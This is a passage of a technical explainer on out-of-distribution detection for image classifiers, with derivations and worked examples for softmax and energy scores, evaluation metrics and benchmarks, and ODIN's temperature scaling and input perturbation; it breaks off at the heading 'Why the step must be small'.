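# Input perturbation and activation clipping for out-of-distribution detection (ODIN, ReAct and their successors)

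## How a trained classifier can flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution (ID). An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, and in research on these classifiers, OOD inputs are usually images that show none of those classes. A detector should accept ID inputs and reject OOD ones. Many detectors are post-hoc methods, which work on an already trained network without changing its weights. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced one called ODIN, which softens the output probabilities and makes a small change to the input. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) introduced another, which caps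 unusually large values inside the network.

A classifier trained to recognise dogs, cats and horses has no correct label for a close-up of woven cloth, but its last step always spreads a total probability of 1 over the three classes. It may well return "dog" at 97 per cent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91 per cent. Such failures can be silent, because whatever acts on the output cannot distinguish a confident wrong answer from a confident right one. Hendrycks and Gimpel worried that a diagnostic model might stay confident on cases that should go to a doctor. Sun and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that encounters an object missing from its training set and does not warn the driver. Krumpl, Avenhaus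 and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, add a food-sorting line that encounters foreign material, possibly an allergen.

An input stays ID in this sense if only its appearance changes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023) counts a car as OOD for an animal classifier but a blurred dog as ID, since "dog" is still the right label. Most of the detectors it tested did much worse when the test included blurred, restyled or resampled ID images, which suggests that they respond to image quality and style as well as content.

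### From image to score

The image enters the network as an array of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. Each unit of a layer outputs one number for that image, its activation. The last layer before the output is the penultimate layer, and its activations together form the feature vector $h(x)$. In the ResNet-18 network that Sun and colleagues trained on small images, this vector has 512 entries. None of them is negative, because the network uses the ReLU function, which replaces every negative value by zero. A final linear layer then computes one raw output, or logit, per class:

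$$f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b$$

For the dog logit, the layer multiplies each activation by the weight that connects it to "dog", adds up the products and adds a constant. One very large activation with a positive weight can therefore lift a logit by itself. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each by the sum. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed taking the largest of these probabilities as a measure of familiarity. This is the softmax score:

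$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the denominator instead. They define an energy that is low for familiar inputs. With its sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar, the energy score is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog yields the logits 6 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. The softmax score is 403.4 / 413.5 = 0.976, and the energy score is log 413.5 = 6.02. Now suppose the woven cloth yields 3, −1 and −2, each three lower. The softmax score is again 0.976, because subtracting 3 from every logit divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The energy score drops to 3.02.

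The logarithm of the softmax score equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues regard this subtraction as the flaw of the softmax score, because the largest logit is also usually higher for ID inputs and the subtraction removes that information. Their example uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number got softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

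"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" also argues that the energy score follows the probability density of the inputs, because training pushes down the energy of training images. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but leaves the usual training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not directly control the overall level of the logits. Whether familiar images end up at a higher level must be measured for each network.

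Neither score measures familiarity directly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such methods confuse being uncertain with being OOD, and that the resulting errors are irreducible. For example, a half-hidden animal that could be a cat or a dog gets a low softmax score although it is ID, while a cloth with a fur-like weave may get a high score although it is OOD. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis (2022) may explain why the scores work as often as they do. As *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) restates it, networks recognise unknowns mainly by the absence of familiar features, and hardly by the presence of new ones. In that paper's experiments, unknown images were harder to detect when they kept more familiar content, which fits the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a wolf should be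 much harder for the dog classifier to flag than a piece of cloth.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that some of the overconfidence comes from the architecture. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is scaled up without limit, it eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each logit changes at its own constant rate. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, for almost every starting input one logit grows faster than all the others by an unlimited margin, and the softmax score tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a constant only delays this. The theorem needs an unbounded input space,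 so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, as Hein and colleagues point out. It does show that a ReLU network's confidence need not fall as inputs move away from the training data, but how confident the network is about a given photograph of cloth has to be measured.

### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

A detector accepts an input as ID if its score $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$, and rejects it otherwise. Researchers usually set $\lambda$ using ID data alone, so that 95 per cent of ID inputs pass. With 100 ID images and 100 OOD images, for example, $\lambda$ would be just below the 95th-highest ID score, so the detector would accept 95 ID images and wrongly reject 5. If 40 of the OOD images also scored at or above $\lambda$, the false positive rate at 95 per cent acceptance, or FPR95, would be 40 per cent. A lower FPR95 is better.

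The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare OOD inputs are, which nobody knows in advance. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, the same detector rejects 60 of them and 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so roughly eight in nine alarms are false.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the share of ID-OOD image pairs in which the ID image has the higher score. The 100 ID images and 100 OOD images form 10,000 pairs, so if the ID image scores higher in 8,700 of them, AUROC is 87 per cent. A score unrelated to the image gets 50 per cent, and one that ranks every ID image above every OOD image gets 100. Because only the order matters, a score can be useless as a probability and still work as a detector. For example, the digit classifier had 91 per cent confidence on noise, but Hendrycks and Gimpel still measured an AUROC of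 90 per cent because real digits scored even higher.

An AUROC below 50 per cent means that OOD images tend to score higher than ID images. At 30 per cent, the OOD image scores higher in 7,000 of the 10,000 pairs. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 70 per cent, but one must know beforehand when to flip it. Sun and colleagues tested a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class of training images, on a ResNet-50 classifier. It reached about 42 per cent AUROC on two collections of scenes and 85 per cent on a collection of textures. Flipping its sign would have raised the AUROC on the scenes to about 58 per cent but lowered it on the textures to 15 per cent.

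Papers differ in how they define FPR95. Liang et al. and Sun et al. treat ID as the positive class, as in the count above. Zhang et al. treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected when the threshold catches 95 per cent of the OOD images. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

### The test sets

Most experiments train a classifier on one labelled dataset, which serves as ID, and use images from other datasets as OOD. Small-scale experiments use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID, which have 10 and 100 classes respectively and each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. For OOD inputs, Liang and colleagues used pure noise and photographs from Tiny ImageNet (objects), LSUN and iSUN (scenes), with the photographs cropped or shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Later work often adds SVHN, the house numbers in Liu and colleagues' example. Experiments on these dataset pairs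 need little compute, which explains much of their popularity, but some pairs are too easy. Zhang and colleagues left out the shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because obvious artifacts make detection trivial.

The large-scale version uses ImageNet-1K, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled the four OOD sets that became customary for it:

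- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs from 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet-1K
- SUN: 10,000 scenes from 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg
- Places: about 10,000 scenes from 50 categories of another scene database
- Textures: 5,640 images of patterns

They also showed why success on CIFAR may not carry over to datasets with more classes. When they trained networks on increasingly large subsets of ImageNet, the FPR95 of the softmax score rose from 17.34 per cent with 50 classes to 76.94 per cent with 1,000.

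Some images in these OOD test sets show ImageNet-1K classes and so are not OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of several sets and found that such images made up 59.5 per cent of the sample from Places, 25.6 per cent from Textures and 2.5 per cent from iNaturalist. The "striped" images in Textures, for instance, often show a zebra. A better network can score worse on these sets because it recognises a background object that a weaker one overlooks. A detector that accepted 95 per cent of the mislabelled images in Places and rejected all the others would have an FPR95 of about 57 per cent there. Any detector with a much lower FPR95 on Places achieves it partly by rejecting images that do contain ImageNet classes.

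OpenOOD is a shared codebase and benchmark that runs many detectors under one protocol so that their results can be compared. It sorts the OOD sets into two groups. In the first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the ID set only in what the images show, while far-OOD sets also differ plainly in style or domain. Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, tunes each method's settings on separate validation images whose classes do not occur among the OOD test images. It adds two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one). It also adds one far-OOD set, OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs that people judged to be OOD. The table gives the benchmark's composition and the AUROC of the two basic scores.

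| ID set | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Softmax score, near / far (%) | Energy score, near / far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (digits), SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 87.6 / 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 80.9 / 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.5 / 90.9 |
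| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 76.0 / 85.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |

The energy score helps on far-OOD images, especially for ImageNet-1K, but changes results on near-OOD images by less than a point in either direction. This advantage is smaller than Liu and colleagues' headline number suggests. On CIFAR-10, switching to the energy score cut their average FPR95 from 51.04 to 33.01 per cent but raised average AUROC by only one point, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, so a change in the shape of the score distributions near that threshold can shift it substantially while the overall ordering hardly changes.

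The ImageNet groups also need careful interpretation. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to judge by meaning alone which images are close to them, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how hard they were for existing detectors. "Near" therefore partly means "hard for the methods of 2023". Bitterwolf and colleagues also found ImageNet-1K classes in 41.6 per cent of the images they sampled from SSB-hard, which makes up half of every near-OOD average on ImageNet.

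### Where a post-hoc method can intervene

With the weights fixed, a method can still intervene at three points between the image and the score. It can alter the pixels before the network processes them, as ODIN does with a small perturbation. It can alter the penultimate activations before the last linear layer reads them, as ReAct does by clipping them. Or it can change how the score is computed from the logits, for example by dividing them all by a temperature, as ODIN also does, or by replacing the softmax score with the energy score. Changing the pixels affects every layer and requires another full pass through the network. Changing the activations requires rerunning only the last linear layer. Changes at the logits take almost no computation but have only one number per class to work with. Liang et al. and Sun et al. both point out that the unmodified network can still label the inputs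 the detector accepts, so its accuracy on those inputs is unchanged.

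## Temperature scaling in ODIN

At the logits, ODIN performs a single division. Before applying the softmax, it divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature $T$:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes. The detector uses the largest of these values, $S(x;T) = \max_i S_i(x;T)$, as its score, so $T = 1$ gives the ordinary softmax score. A higher temperature pulls all the probabilities towards $1/N$. This can change which of two images scores higher, and detection depends only on how the scores rank the images. The top class for each image stays the same, because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order.

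Take a classifier with the classes dog, cat, car and truck. Image A, a photograph of a dog, gets the logits (10, 8, 0, 0). Image B shows none of the four classes and gets (3.098, 0, 0, 0).

| Temperature | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.611 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.312 |
| 100 | 0.2639 | 0.2559 |
| 1000 | 0.25138 | 0.25058 |

The two images tie at $T = 1$, and A scores higher at every $T > 1$. Dividing the softmax's numerator and denominator by the exponential of the largest logit gives a score of $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is a sum with one term for each rival class. The further a class's logit lies below the largest, the smaller its term. For A, nearly all of $r$ comes from "cat", which contributes 0.135. For B, three rivals contribute 0.045 each, for the same total. Raising $T$ to 2 replaces each term by its square root. The cat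 term grows to 0.368, but B's three terms grow to 0.212 each, or 0.637 together, so B's score falls further.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) state the general result for classifiers of user requests to a dialogue system in *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification*. If a familiar and an unfamiliar request tie at $T = 1$, and the familiar one has the more uneven remaining logits, the familiar one scores at least as high at any $T > 1$. Here "more uneven" means that the more even set of terms can be turned into the less even one by repeatedly shifting value from a smaller term to a larger one. A larger variance alone does not guarantee the result. With only two classes, each image has just one remaining logit, so no temperature can change the order of any two images.

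### The expansion for large temperatures

Liang and colleagues explain the effect with a Taylor expansion. Write $\hat{y}$ for the top class and $\Delta_i = f_{\hat{y}} - f_i$ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $i$. The score is then exactly

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

If $T$ is much larger than the gaps, each exponent is close to zero, and $e^{-u} \approx 1 - u + u^2/2$ is a good approximation. Summing over the classes gives

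$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \Delta_i + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$$

Two averages over the $N-1$ rival classes now describe the image. $U_1$ is the mean gap and $U_2$ the mean squared gap:

$$U_1 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \Delta_i, \qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \Delta_i^2$$

With these, the denominator equals $N - (N-1)\,(U_1 - U_2/2T)/T$. The score therefore rises and falls with

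$$\frac{U_1 - U_2/2T}{T}$$

The score is an increasing function of this quantity, which is enough to determine the ranking. Liang and colleagues call the score proportional to it, but this is not strictly true.

$U_2$ mixes two things. Writing each gap as its mean plus a deviation from the mean, squaring and averaging gives

$$U_2 = U_1^2 + \text{variance of the gaps}$$

because the deviations add up to zero and the cross term disappears. Every gap is the same top logit minus one of the others, so the variance of the gaps is also the variance of the remaining logits. For two images with equal $U_1$, then, the one with the larger $U_2$ has the more scattered remaining logits.

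Liang and colleagues combine this expansion with two observations. The top logit stands further above the rest for ID images, so they have a larger $U_1$, which raises their score. But among images with equal $U_1$, ID images also tend to have a larger $U_2$, which lowers it. They attribute the larger $U_2$ to the classes a network learns resembling one another to different degrees; for example, a dog looks much like a cat and nothing like a truck. Since the expansion divides $U_2$ by $2T$, a large temperature makes the $U_2$ term negligible but preserves the benefit of a larger $U_1$. Image A has a $U_1$ of 7.33 and a $U_2$ of 68, against 3.10 and 9.60 for image B. At $T = 1000$, the $U_2$ term subtracts only 0.034 from A's $U_1$.

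The expansion is unreliable at the starting point, $T = 1$, where the gaps are not small compared with the temperature. For image A it would give a score of 0.012 instead of 0.881. The exact formula still leads to the same conclusion. The function $e^{-\Delta/T}$ is convex, so for a given mean gap the sum in the denominator is smallest, and the score highest, when all the gaps are equal. If A's three gaps were all 7.33, its softmax score at $T = 1$ would be 0.998. Its one small gap lowers the score to 0.881, the same as for an image whose mean gap is less than half as large.

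### Evidence from trained networks

Liang and colleagues measured both quantities on a DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers) trained on CIFAR-10. $U_1$ tended to be higher for CIFAR-10 images than for images from the OOD sets. Among images with the same $U_1$, the average $U_2$ was also generally higher for CIFAR-10. They also show the logits of two images. For a dog, the "cat" logit was slightly below the "dog" logit, and the vehicle logits were far lower. For a crop from Tiny ImageNet, one logit stood out and the others were close together, as in image B.

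Later measurements on another architecture also show a larger $U_1$ for ID images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the average top logit and the average of the remaining logits for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The difference between the two is the average $U_1$, which is 9.14 for CIFAR-10 test images, 7.29 for CIFAR-100, 6.62 for Tiny ImageNet and about 4.7 for both Textures and SVHN. The gap between ID and OOD images is therefore much smaller for the near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

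Without perturbation, raising the temperature improved the FPR95 and AUROC of the networks that Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, but the improvement levelled off above about $T = 100$. This plateau follows from the expansion: for logits like those of image A, $U_2/2T$ is 3.4 at $T = 10$, almost half of $U_1$, but only 0.34 at $T = 100$. Liang and colleagues also prove that, without perturbation, the detection error converges to a constant that depends only on $U_1$, which does not vary with temperature. The evidence for the claim about dogs, cats and trucks is therefore the improvement before the plateau and the direct plots of $U_2$, not the plateau itself, which would appear for any network.

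The position of the plateau depends on the scale of the logits. Only the ratio $f_i/T$ enters the formula, so a network with logits ten times as large needs ten times the temperature for the same effect. CLIP, a model that compares an image with written class names, produces similarities between −1 and 1, so no gap can exceed 2, and $T = 20$ is enough to keep every exponent within 0.1 of zero.

The mechanism also depends on the OOD images having flatter remaining logits, which is not the case for images that resemble the training classes. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and compared its logits for an apple, which was in the training classes, and a red pepper, which was not. The two sets of logits were similar, with the second and third largest close to the first in both. Temperature scaling cannot separate two images whose logits have the same gaps.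 In their joint search over temperature and perturbation size, $T = 1$ worked best for the 20 held-out classes and for some of the noise images, so a large temperature is not always better.

### What remains in the limit

As $T$ grows, $T\,(N - 1/S)$ approaches $(N-1)\,U_1$, so the ranking of the images approaches the ranking by $U_1$. That quantity has a simpler form. Adding up the gaps subtracts every logit once from $N$ copies of the top logit, which gives

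$$U_1 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\max_i f_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f_j\right)$$

Because the factor in front is the same for all images, ODIN ranks images by the top logit minus the mean logit in the limit of large temperature. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a large temperature as returning the softmax score to logit space. This is correct for the gaps between logits, but the score does not recover their overall level.

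The relation to the energy score becomes clear after taking logarithms and multiplying by $T$:

$$T \log S(x;T) = \max_i f_i - T\log\sum_j e^{f_j/T}$$

At $T = 1$ the subtracted term is the energy score, which nearly cancels the top logit. For image A, the top logit is 10 and the subtracted term is 10.127. At a large temperature the subtracted term approaches the mean logit plus the constant $T \log N$. Image A's mean logit is 4.5, so subtracting it from the top logit leaves 5.5, ignoring the constant. Temperature scaling therefore fixes much of the flaw that Liu and colleagues saw in the softmax score, without changing the network or using the energy score.

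Ranking by the top logit alone, or by the energy score, also separates A from B. The methods give different results when all of an image's logits shift by the same amount. Image C in the next table has A's logits, each lowered by 7.

| Image | Logits | Softmax score, $T=1$ | Softmax score, $T=1000$ | Top minus mean | Top logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 8, 0, 0) | 0.881 | 0.25138 | 5.50 | 10 | 10.127 |
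| B | (3.098, 0, 0, 0) | 0.881 | 0.25058 | 2.32 | 3.098 | 3.225 |
| C | (3, 1, −7, −7) | 0.881 | 0.25138 | 5.50 | 3 | 3.127 |

At a high temperature, the softmax score ranks C equal to A, whereas the top logit and the energy score rank C below B. The high-temperature score gives more weight to the size of the gaps between logits than the ordinary softmax score does. It differs from the top logit only by subtracting the mean logit, so the two would rank images identically if every image had the same mean logit.

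The mean logit matters more in some networks than in others. In the ResNet-50 measured by Liang, Hou and colleagues, the top logit was on average 3.51 higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN, and subtracting the mean logit widened the difference to 4.02. In a CLIP model with the ImageNet classes, subtracting the mean widened the difference between ImageNet and Textures from 2.10 to 3.72, because the Textures images had a lower top logit on average but higher remaining logits. These averages don't measure how much the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images overlap, but they suggest that subtracting the mean should help CLIP more.

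Liang, Hou and colleagues turned the mean gap into a detector, LogitGap, whose basic formula is $U_1$. The version they tested on CLIP keeps only the highest fifth of the logits. Averaged over three OOD sets for ImageNet, its AUROC was 79.2 per cent, against 77.0 for the top logit and 74.8 for the energy score. In a separate test with 100 ImageNet classes, including too many low logits made FPR95 worse. This is evidence against treating the infinite-temperature limit as ideal, because that limit weights every class equally, however irrelevant. A moderate temperature gives less weight to differences among distant classes, because $e^{-\Delta/T}$ is almost flat once the gap is several times $T$.

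They also claim that LogitGap's advantage over the softmax score increases with temperature. This cannot hold in the high-temperature limit for the version that uses all the logits, because the softmax ranking approaches the LogitGap ranking as $T$ grows. If both detectors accept 95 per cent of the ID images, their error rates must therefore converge.

For CLIP, *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) proves that scoring images with a softmax at a moderately large temperature accepts fewer OOD images than scoring them by the raw top similarity. The proof assumes that an OOD image's lower similarities are, on average, within a fixed distance of its second highest. This is the same flat profile as image B's, and whether real images have it must be tested empirically.

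### The difference from calibration

Temperature scaling is better known as a way to calibrate a classifier. A calibrated classifier correctly labels 80 per cent of the images to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. To calibrate a classifier, one fits a single $T$ on a validation set of labelled ID images held back from training. Joy, Pinto and colleagues, in *Sample-Dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, note that this fixed value typically improves calibration on average over a test set. According to *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018), the fit misses the best temperature when the validation set is too small.

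ODIN uses the same division to rank images rather than to calibrate the classifier. At $T = 1000$, the DenseNet of Liang and colleagues is extremely underconfident, since it labels about 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but its confidence is close to 10 per cent on every image. The tiny differences that remain still put the images in a useful order. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) presents ODIN's temperature as calibration that makes the softmax score more accurate, but that cannot explain why such a high temperature helps. Even a temperature that calibrates the classifier perfectly on ID images guarantees nothing about its confidence on OOD images, because it is fitted without them.

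### A separate temperature for each input

Other methods let the temperature vary from image to image. Some learn it during training, so they are not post-hoc. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2023) proposes a training strategy that lets the network estimate a temperature for each sample. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) combines a learned temperature with the energy score.

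Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues (2024), in *ATS*, short for adaptive temperature scaling, compute the temperature for a network that is already trained. First they run training images through it and record the average activation of many layers, counting negative values as zero. For a new image, they look up where its average falls in each layer's recorded distribution. If $F_l$ is the share of training images with an average no higher than the new one, the layer's p-value is

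$$p_l = 2\min(F_l,\ 1 - F_l)$$

which is small if the activation is unusually low or unusually high. The temperature combines all the layers:

$$\hat{T}(x) = -2\sum_l \log p_l$$

With two layers, the temperature is 2.8 when both p-values are 0.5 and 18.4 when both are 0.01. A top logit of 10 shrinks to 3.6 in the first case and to 0.54 in the second. Unlike ODIN's temperature, this one adds a second measure of unfamiliarity from the earlier layers and lowers the score of images that look unusual there.

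The table gives results before and after adding ATS, averaged over eight OOD sets for CIFAR-100 and six for ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50: FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.46 → 31.21 | 77.07 → 92.25 | 66.52 → 42.73 | 82.95 → 89.57 |
| Top logit | 66.61 → 31.15 | 84.19 → 92.24 | 62.86 → 42.75 | 85.86 → 89.56 |
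| Energy | 66.10 → 35.28 | 84.45 → 88.74 | 63.52 → 63.52 | 85.53 → 79.94 |

Much of the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from the earlier layers. Using $\hat{T}$ alone as the score gave an FPR95 of 40.53 per cent, far better than any of the three logit scores alone. The method fails where those layers contain little useful information. On Places365, with CIFAR-100 as ID, the method raised the FPR95 of the softmax score from 82.28 to 86.98 per cent. Shallow layers worked best for SVHN, while detection on most of the ImageNet OOD sets depended on deeper ones.

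*AdaSCALE* (2025) argues that ATS needs the whole training set to estimate its layer statistics reliably. Krumpl and colleagues used a random 200,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million images, so a large sample can be enough. Still, someone who has only the trained network cannot use the method. ATS added 5 to 12 per cent to the computation per image.

Each layer adds 2 to the temperature of an average training image, so with 25 layers the temperature would be about 50. At such high temperatures, the softmax score ranks images roughly by the top logit minus the mean logit, divided by $\hat{T}$. If the mean varies little, this is nearly the same as ranking by the scaled top logit, and the first two rows of the table are indeed almost equal. The energy score of the scaled logits instead approaches $\log N$ plus the mean logit divided by $\hat{T}$, so it depends little on the top logit. This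 probably explains why ATS lowered the AUROC of the energy score on ImageNet but raised it for the other two scores.

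## Input perturbation in ODIN

Raising the temperature beyond about 100 brings little benefit. To improve detection further, Liang and colleagues also changed the image slightly to make the network more confident in the class it had already predicted. This raises the scores of both ID and OOD images, so it helps only if the ID scores rise more.

### The algorithm

ODIN processes each image in five steps:

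1. Run the image $x$ through the network, divide the logits by $T$, and note the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and its score $S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)$ with respect to the input. The gradient contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the log score would change if that value increased.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the log score.
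4. Run the changed image $\tilde{x}$ through the network and compute its score $S(\tilde{x};T)$.
5. Accept the image as ID if this score is above the threshold.

Liang and colleagues write the third step as

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right)$$

The two minus signs cancel, so this is a step along the sign of the gradient. If the gradient for three pixel values is (2, −0.5, 0) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0014, the first value rises by 0.0014, the second falls by 0.0014 and the third stays the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.0014 is about a third of the smallest brightness difference an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

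The step comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with a small change computed to make a classifier fail. In the version by Goodfellow and colleagues that inspired ODIN, the attacker knows the true class $y$ and moves every pixel value so that the score of that class falls:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log S_{y}(x)\right)$$

If the network classifies the image correctly and both methods use the same temperature, the gradients are identical and the two steps are exact opposites. ODIN needs no label, because it always uses the predicted class. For an OOD image, the predicted class is necessarily wrong, so ODIN increases the network's confidence in a wrong prediction.

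The second step requires a backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the pixels. Passing a gradient back through a layer takes about as many multiplications as computing the layer's output, so ODIN's two forward passes and one backward pass take roughly three times the computation of an ordinary prediction. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from every layer, which an ordinary prediction can discard. Someone who can only query the network for its outputs cannot run a backward pass. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the backward pass and the second forward pass are unnecessary, and only the division by $T$ remains.

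### How far the score rises

Let $g$ be the gradient from the second step, with one entry $g_i$ per pixel value. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$\log S_{\hat{y}}(x+\delta;T) \approx \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

In ODIN, $\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$. A number times its own sign is its absolute value, so

$$\log S_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) + \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

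where the L1 norm $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. In this approximation, no other change that keeps every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original raises the score further.

At a large temperature, the log score is approximately a constant plus $U_1$, the mean gap between the top logit and the others, times a small positive factor:

$$\log S(x;T) \approx -\log N + \frac{N-1}{NT}\,U_1(x)$$

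The factor is the same for every image and every pixel, so the gradients of $\log S$ and $U_1$ have the same signs. Stepping along the gradient of the log score is therefore the same as stepping along the gradient of $U_1$, and

$$U_1(\tilde{x}) \approx U_1(x) + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x U_1(x) \rVert_1$$

Suppose an ID image and an OOD image both have $U_1 = 5$, so temperature scaling cannot separate them. The gradient of $U_1$ has an L1 norm of 1500 for the ID image and 500 for the OOD image. With $\varepsilon = 0.0012$, the perturbation raises $U_1$ by 1.8 to 6.8 for the ID image and by 0.6 to 5.6 for the OOD image, so a threshold at 6 separates them.

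A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a norm of 1500 means an average slope of about 0.5 per value. Each pixel value contributes about 0.0006 to $U_1$, but the contributions all have the same sign and add up to 1.8. With ten classes and $T = 1000$, the score itself changes very little, from 0.10045 for both images to 0.10062 for the ID image and 0.10051 for the OOD image.

To first order, ODIN ranks images by the gap between the top logit and the rest, plus $\varepsilon$ times the norm of that gap's gradient with respect to the pixels, where $\varepsilon$ is the step size. If every image had the same gradient norm, the perturbation would raise all scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. If OOD images had larger norms than in-distribution images, the perturbation would make detection worse.

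### Evidence that ID images have larger gradients

Liang and colleagues measured the gradient norm on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. At $T = 1000$, it tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for images from most of the OOD sets. The average norm was still higher for CIFAR-10 when they compared images with equal softmax scores, so confidence alone does not explain the difference, and the norm can add information to the score.

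This is direct evidence that the gradient contains extra information, at least for that network and those datasets. But the comparison is between averages, and there are exceptions. For the LSUN crops, the best step size tried was zero on all three CIFAR-10 networks. The paper also offers no theory of why ID images should have larger gradients, although it notes that the pattern fits the known sensitivity of softmax scores to small changes in ID images. The pattern also agrees with the familiarity hypothesis. If a network responds mainly to learned features, an image with many of them may have more places where a small change strengthens the prediction.

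The comparison at equal scores also held at $T = 1$, where it matters even more. Differentiating the exact formula for the score gives

$$\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} S_i(x;T)\, \nabla_x \Delta_i(x)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $i$. The slope of each gap counts in proportion to the rival class's probability. If the top class has a probability of 0.999 at $T = 1$, the weights of all its rivals together add up to 0.001, and the gradient almost vanishes however steep the gaps are. At $T = 1000$, every class has a probability close to $1/N$, so all the gaps count about equally. A high temperature therefore also prevents confident images from having small gradients merely because they are confident.

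### Why the step must be small

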